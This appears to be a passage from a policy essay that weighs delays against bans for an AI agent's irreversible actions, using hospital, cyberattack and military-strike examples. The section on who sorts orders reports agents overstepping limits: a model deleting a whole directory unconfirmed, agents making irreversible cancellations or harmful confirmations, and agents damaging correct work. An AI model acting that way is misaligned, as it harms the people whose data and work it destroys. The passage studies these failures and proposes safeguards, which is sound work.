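The left side is the harm that the delay prevents on average. Knowing what kind of action the AI would take helps in estimating *H*. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those it can exactly undo, those that someone can only make up for with money or effort, and those that are permanent. *H* is close to zero for the first two, such as reading or renaming a file. For the third, such as cancelling a non-refundable booking, *H* is the money or effort needed to put things right, and for the fourth, such as publishing a secret, it is the whole harm. *Designing for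 Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step can also limit which later mistakes an agent can correct, so *H* should include the harm from those it no longer can.

The figures in the three cases below are illustrative. In the first, 1% of a hospital's orders for permanent deletion are mistakes, an hour's wait reveals half of them, and each mistaken deletion does $2 million of harm. For each order, the wait prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × $2 million = $10,000 of harm and costs $200. The wait would be worthwhile as long as more than one order in 5,000 was a mistake.

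A longer wait is not necessarily better. Most people who notice a mistake may do so quickly, while the harm from the delay keeps growing.

| Length of wait | Chance of revealing a mistake | Harm prevented | Cost of waiting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10% | $2,000 | $33 | $1,967 |
| 1 hour | 50% | $10,000 | $200 | $9,800 |
| 4 hours | 56% | $11,200 | $800 | $10,400 |
| 24 hours | 60% | $12,000 | $4,800 | $7,200 |

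Four hours is the best of these. The next 20 hours would prevent another $800 of harm and cost another $4,000.

In the second case, a security officer orders the AI to disconnect a server that intruders seem to have taken over. There is a 5% chance of a false alarm, and disconnecting a healthy server would do $20,000 of lasting harm. If waiting revealed half of the false alarms, it would prevent an expected 0.05 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $500 of harm, but the attack would do an expected $50,000 of damage in the meantime. The $50,000 already allows for the 5% chance that there is no attack, so a real attack would do about $52,600 of damage. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the officer thinks the alarm is at least 84% likely to be false.

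The third case is a military strike. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the target is wrong, waiting would reveal half of such errors, and a mistaken strike would kill 100 people. Waiting would save 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 life on average. But it would also give the enemy time to act, which might result in an expected loss of 0.2 to 5 lives. The test can't determine whether to wait, because the expected saving of 1 life falls within that range.

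The commander needs to find out both how much waiting could lose and how likely a mistake is. The loss from waiting is probably near the bottom of the range if the target is a building that has stood unused for years, and near the top if it is a missile launcher about to fire. If the chance of a mistake is above 10%, waiting would save lives even at the highest estimate of that loss. If it is below 0.4%, waiting would not save lives even at the lowest estimate. A warning that the intelligence is years old, like the one officers reportedly received before the strike on Minab, could raise the chance of a mistake well above 2%.

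### How the four views differ

The table gives the likely verdict of each view on the three orders, and on a rule that delays every order an AI receives.

| View | Permanent deletion | Hacked server | Military strike | Every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein | Wait | Act at once | Wait if little is lost by it | Reject |
| Graham and Wiener | Keep a recoverable copy, or wait | Act at once | Wait only for doubtful targets that will not move | Reject |
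| Gardiner | Wait if the loss would be disastrous | Act at once | Wait if little is lost by it | Reject |
| Lexical model | Wait | Act at once | Whichever makes a catastrophe less likely | Accept only if it makes a catastrophe less likely than any other policy |

All four would delay the deletion. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2017) describes precaution against irreversible harm as paying a premium to preserve the existing situation while new information arrives. Here the premium is $200 an hour. Graham and Wiener would first look for a way to lower both risks, such as the recoverable copy. Gardiner's principle may not apply to ordinary files, because the hospital has rough odds and could survive a $2 million loss. It would apply if nobody knew the odds and the files were the only record of patients' drug allergies.

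Under the lexical model, how long the hospital should wait depends on whether losing the files counts as a catastrophe. If it doesn't, the hospital should weigh ordinary costs and benefits and wait about four hours. If it does, the hospital should wait the full day, because that makes the catastrophe slightly less likely, and should wait a week if that would reveal even one more mistake in a million. This is a poor way to set the length of a delay, because the model would end the wait only when more waiting would stop revealing mistakes or would make some other catastrophe more likely.

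None of the views supports waiting to disconnect the server. Even under maximin, a precautionary rule, the officer should act at once, because the worst result of waiting is an attack that spreads through the hospital, while the worst result of acting is $20,000 of disruption.

The views differ on the strike. When there are no usable probabilities, Sunstein advises comparing the worst outcomes on each side and asking what the safer choice would give up. If the target is a building, waiting gives up little, so Sunstein and Gardiner would both favor waiting. If it is a launcher, Gardiner's principle gives no guidance, because people might die whichever choice the commander makes. Graham and Wiener would add that the people inside a wrongly chosen building have no voice in the decision, and an expected total of one life saved and one life lost doesn't show whose lives they are.

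The lexical model handles this case badly if both outcomes count as catastrophes. In its simple form, every catastrophe gets the same score, so a strike that kills 100 children and a missile that kills 1,000 people count equally. As Stefánsson notes, Steel and Bartha have a more general version, in which people minimise the expected number of catastrophes, but it still treats each one as equally bad. Under that version, if waiting would make the mistaken strike one percentage point less likely and the missile attack half a point more likely, the commander should wait, even though the expected deaths would rise by four.

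Every view counts against a blanket delay, although the rule does tell the AI clearly what to do. The reason for the rule is open to Sunstein's original objection, because waiting can do harm too. A hospital that thinks only of deleted files, with what Sunstein calls a narrow "viewscreen", will like the blanket rule until it has to act quickly on a drug recall. Graham and Wiener would reject the rule for similar reasons, though they would also count its side benefits, such as extra time to notice that a stranger has stolen the administrator's password.

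The lexical model also favours a selective delay, because a policy that exempted responses to drug recalls and cyberattacks would very probably make catastrophe less likely than delaying everything would. But if delaying everything made catastrophe even slightly less likely than any other policy, the hospital would have to do it, however much time it wasted.

### Is a delay easier to justify than a ban?

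A short delay meets Gardiner's condition about gains more often than a ban does, because only time is lost. For example, a hospital that makes its AI wait an hour before deleting anything keeps nearly all the benefits of deletion. If it banned deletion altogether, it would have to pay for storage forever and might break patient privacy law.

The law already uses waits in this way. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) describes compulsory waiting periods for sterilisation, marriage, divorce and gun purchases, which separate the choice from the action and leave people time to back out. Sunstein's examples include ten days for a gun in California, three days for a marriage licence in Florida unless the couple takes a course, and 90 days before a divorce becomes final in Massachusetts.

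Courts face a similar choice when they issue a temporary order before a full hearing. Brooks (2023) argues that judges should give weight to keeping options open, because they will get to reconsider. Bray's *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* lists protecting the court's later options as one of three functions of such orders.

The best evidence for this argument comes from South Korea, which introduced a cooling-off period for divorce. According to a study by Dainn Wie and Hyoungjong Kim that Sunstein cites, the wait lowered the divorce rate. It affected couples who blamed differences in personality or money troubles, but had no significant effect where the cause was dishonesty, abuse or conflict with relatives. The wait seems to have changed only the decisions that were most open to reconsideration, which a ban on divorce could not have done. But someone leaving an abusive spouse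 still had to wait, a harm that belongs in *d*(*t*).

A delay may also give up more than time, depending on what happens when it ends. The order can go ahead unless someone objects, or it can lapse unless the principal confirms it again. If it lapses, the delay may become a ban. In a study of mail-in forms that Sunstein describes, people thought there was about an 80% chance that they would send in their forms within 30 days, but only 31% did. Reminders made no difference, while a simpler process raised the share to about 54%. Busy principals may likewise fail to confirm orders they still want.

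Letting the order go ahead avoids this problem but protects nobody if no one reviews it. A sensible hospital would set the default separately for each kind of order, so that an unconfirmed deletion lapses and an unconfirmed recall goes ahead. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a middle course, in which an agent's action waits until a condition is met, such as a completed security check. If a deadline passes first, the system reassesses the action and often refers it to a person.

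The argument also relies on the chance to act later. Under a set of principles for AI behaviour in *SIGMA* (2026), a model should accept a worse expected outcome to avoid irreversible harm, on the grounds that "missed opportunities can usually be revisited while catastrophic errors cannot." This holds for the deletion, which the AI can carry out just as well tomorrow. It fails in an emergency, when a worm keeps spreading through a network or nurses keep giving patients a contaminated drug while the AI waits. Acting later does not undo the harm already done to those patients.

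A delay is therefore usually easier to justify than a ban on the same order, but it protects less and may still be worse than acting at once. If nobody is likely to spot the mistake, *q*(*t*) is close to zero and waiting has drawbacks but almost no benefit. A hospital should want its AI to refuse an order to publish instructions for making a dangerous virus, because an hour's wait would only postpone the harm.

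### Rivals who do not wait

Sometimes waiting is harmful only because others do not wait. Suppose two hospitals tell their AIs to buy the last ventilators from a supplier. Waiting an hour would save each hospital $300 on average by catching mistaken purchases, but a hospital that waits alone loses the ventilators, which costs it $5,000, so neither will wait by itself. If the supplier held all orders for an hour and then filled them in the order they arrived, each hospital could check its purchase without losing its place.

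This is a small version of the race between AI developers that Tan modelled, and the solution is similar, since a delay shared by all parties can pass the test even when a delay by one party fails it. But a shared rule does not help against an attacker or an enemy, because they will not agree to it.

### Adding up delays and risks

One short wait matters little, but an AI service may handle millions of instructions, and the waits could add up. Sunstein argues that paperwork adds up in the same way. Each government form may seem a minor burden, but Americans spend 9.78 billion hours on federal forms in a year.

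Suppose an AI receives a million orders, of which 1,000 are permanent deletions like the hospital's and the rest are routine. A mistake in a routine order does only $100 of lasting harm, and an hour's wait costs $20. If mistakes are as likely as they are for the deletions, and as likely to be caught, holding a routine order for an hour prevents an average of 50 cents of harm, for a net loss of $19.50. Holding only the deletions brings a net benefit of $9.8 million. Holding every order brings a net loss of about $9.7 million, even though no single wait costs more than $200.

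Small risks add up across many orders, but so does the cost of waiting. Suppose a hospital handles 10,000 orders a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that causes a $2 million loss. If an hour's wait costs $200 per order and catches half of the mistakes, it prevents $100 of harm per order on average, so it fails the cost-benefit test for each order. It also fails for all of them together, because the hospital would spend $2 million a year on waiting to prevent an expected $1 million in losses.

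The hospital should still do something, since it expects to lose $2 million a year. A backup system that cost $100,000 and made 90% of the losses recoverable would save $1.8 million. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke favour "dual purpose" precautions, which do some good even if they fail at their main job. Backups qualify because they also protect against broken disks. When many small risks add up, a safeguard that covers all of them may be worth far more than waiting separately on each one. *Revisable by Design* similarly concludes that a better AI model cannot remove the burden of reversing an action that has no exact undo. Developers have to change the tools so that more actions are reversible, or delay the steps that can't be reversed.

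The calculations above assume that a second loss is as bad as the first, and that the hospital survives both. If one loss would close the hospital, its managers might reasonably pay more than $2 million a year to avoid it. Steel and Bartha's version of the lexical model has an advantage here over a rule that considers each order alone. They apply it to the long-run risk of catastrophe, so someone who follows it would look at the year's orders together.

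Some harms come from many orders combined. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives the example of easy mortgages, which did little damage one at a time but together contributed to a housing crash. Similarly, thousands of people might tell their AIs to withdraw their savings from a bank that is rumoured to be in trouble. Each order is sensible and does almost no harm alone, so under the test no AI should wait, but together the withdrawals could make the bank fail. Only someone who can see all the orders, such as the bank or its regulator, can judge whether to delay them.

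### Who sorts the orders

A selective delay requires someone to decide which instructions to hold. The AI could do this because it reads every instruction, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In one test in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the model Gemini 3 Flash was told to permanently delete every file and folder in a documents directory. It did so without asking for confirmation and reported success.

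An agent may fail to stop even when it has seen the fact that makes an action harmful. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which a fact about a person made the final click harmful. When asked directly, agents said to stop in 29% to 45% of the harmful tasks if the fact was on the record in front of them, and in 2% to 14% if they had read it several screens earlier. Asking the question before the final click reduced harmful confirmations by only about 5 percentage points for agents that did not reason first, and 12 for those that did.

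Some AI agents treat reversible and irreversible actions differently. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated some ambiguous requests with an action that the agent could undo. In one version of the test, four of 13 agents became 21 to 44 percentage points more likely to act. But some agents mentioned the ambiguity too late. In 63% of the cases where Qwen3.5-27B acted in one set of runs, it told the user about a second possible match only after making an irreversible cancellation. Sending that message first and waiting briefly before cancelling would have given the user time to respond.

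A fixed rule about types of action needs less judgment. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied users who wrongly accused an agent of making an error, a problem close to that of a mistaken principal. The agent often responded by damaging correct work. The researchers added a gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time, which reduced needless corrections by about 72%. A written rule that required such evidence, with no gate to enforce it, reduced them by about 69%, so much of the benefit may come from making the agent look for evidence.

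Any sorter will make both of the gatekeeper's errors. Sunstein discusses the same problem in welfare programmes, where officials can count the eligible people they exclude and the ineligible people they include. If the two errors matter equally, the best sorter is the one that makes the fewest in total, but people may reasonably think one is worse.

In the earlier example of a million orders, a sorter that holds 90% of the deletions and wrongly holds 5% of the routine orders would hold 900 deletions and 49,950 routine orders, so about 98% of its holds would be needless. The last column of the table adds emergencies, assuming that one routine order in 1,000 is urgent and that holding each one does $50,000 of harm.

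| Policy | Net benefit without emergencies | Net benefit with emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Hold exactly the deletions | $9.8 million | $9.8 million |
| Use the imperfect sorter | $7.8 million | $5.3 million |
| Hold every order | −$9.7 million | −$59.6 million |

A sorter does far better here than a blanket delay, even if most of its holds are needless. Those needless holds cost about $1 million in total, much less than the harm that the useful ones prevent. Holding an urgent order does much more harm than holding a routine one. If more than about one in 320 of the needless holds fell on an emergency, the hospital would do better with no delay at all. The sorter's designers should therefore test it on emergencies first. Frequent needless holds may also cause approval fatigue among the staff.

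An "urgent" button would release emergency orders quickly, but an intruder or an administrator who is confident about a mistaken order could also press it. A hospital could instead let a second person release the order, or limit the button to reversible actions, such as disconnecting a server.

Somebody must also decide how dangerous an order has to be before the AI waits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar job to deployers, the organisations that use an agent, who are to set thresholds for intervention based on their own circumstances and tolerance for risk. Deployers know their work best, but they may not bear the harm. Suppose only $10,000 of the $2 million loss from a mistaken deletion falls on the hospital, and the rest falls on patients whose treatment goes wrong. A hospital that counts only its own losses will calculate that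 an hour's wait saves it $50 and costs $200, and let the AI delete the files at once. Patients have a good case for a legal minimum that the hospital cannot waive, at least for orders that would permanently destroy their records.
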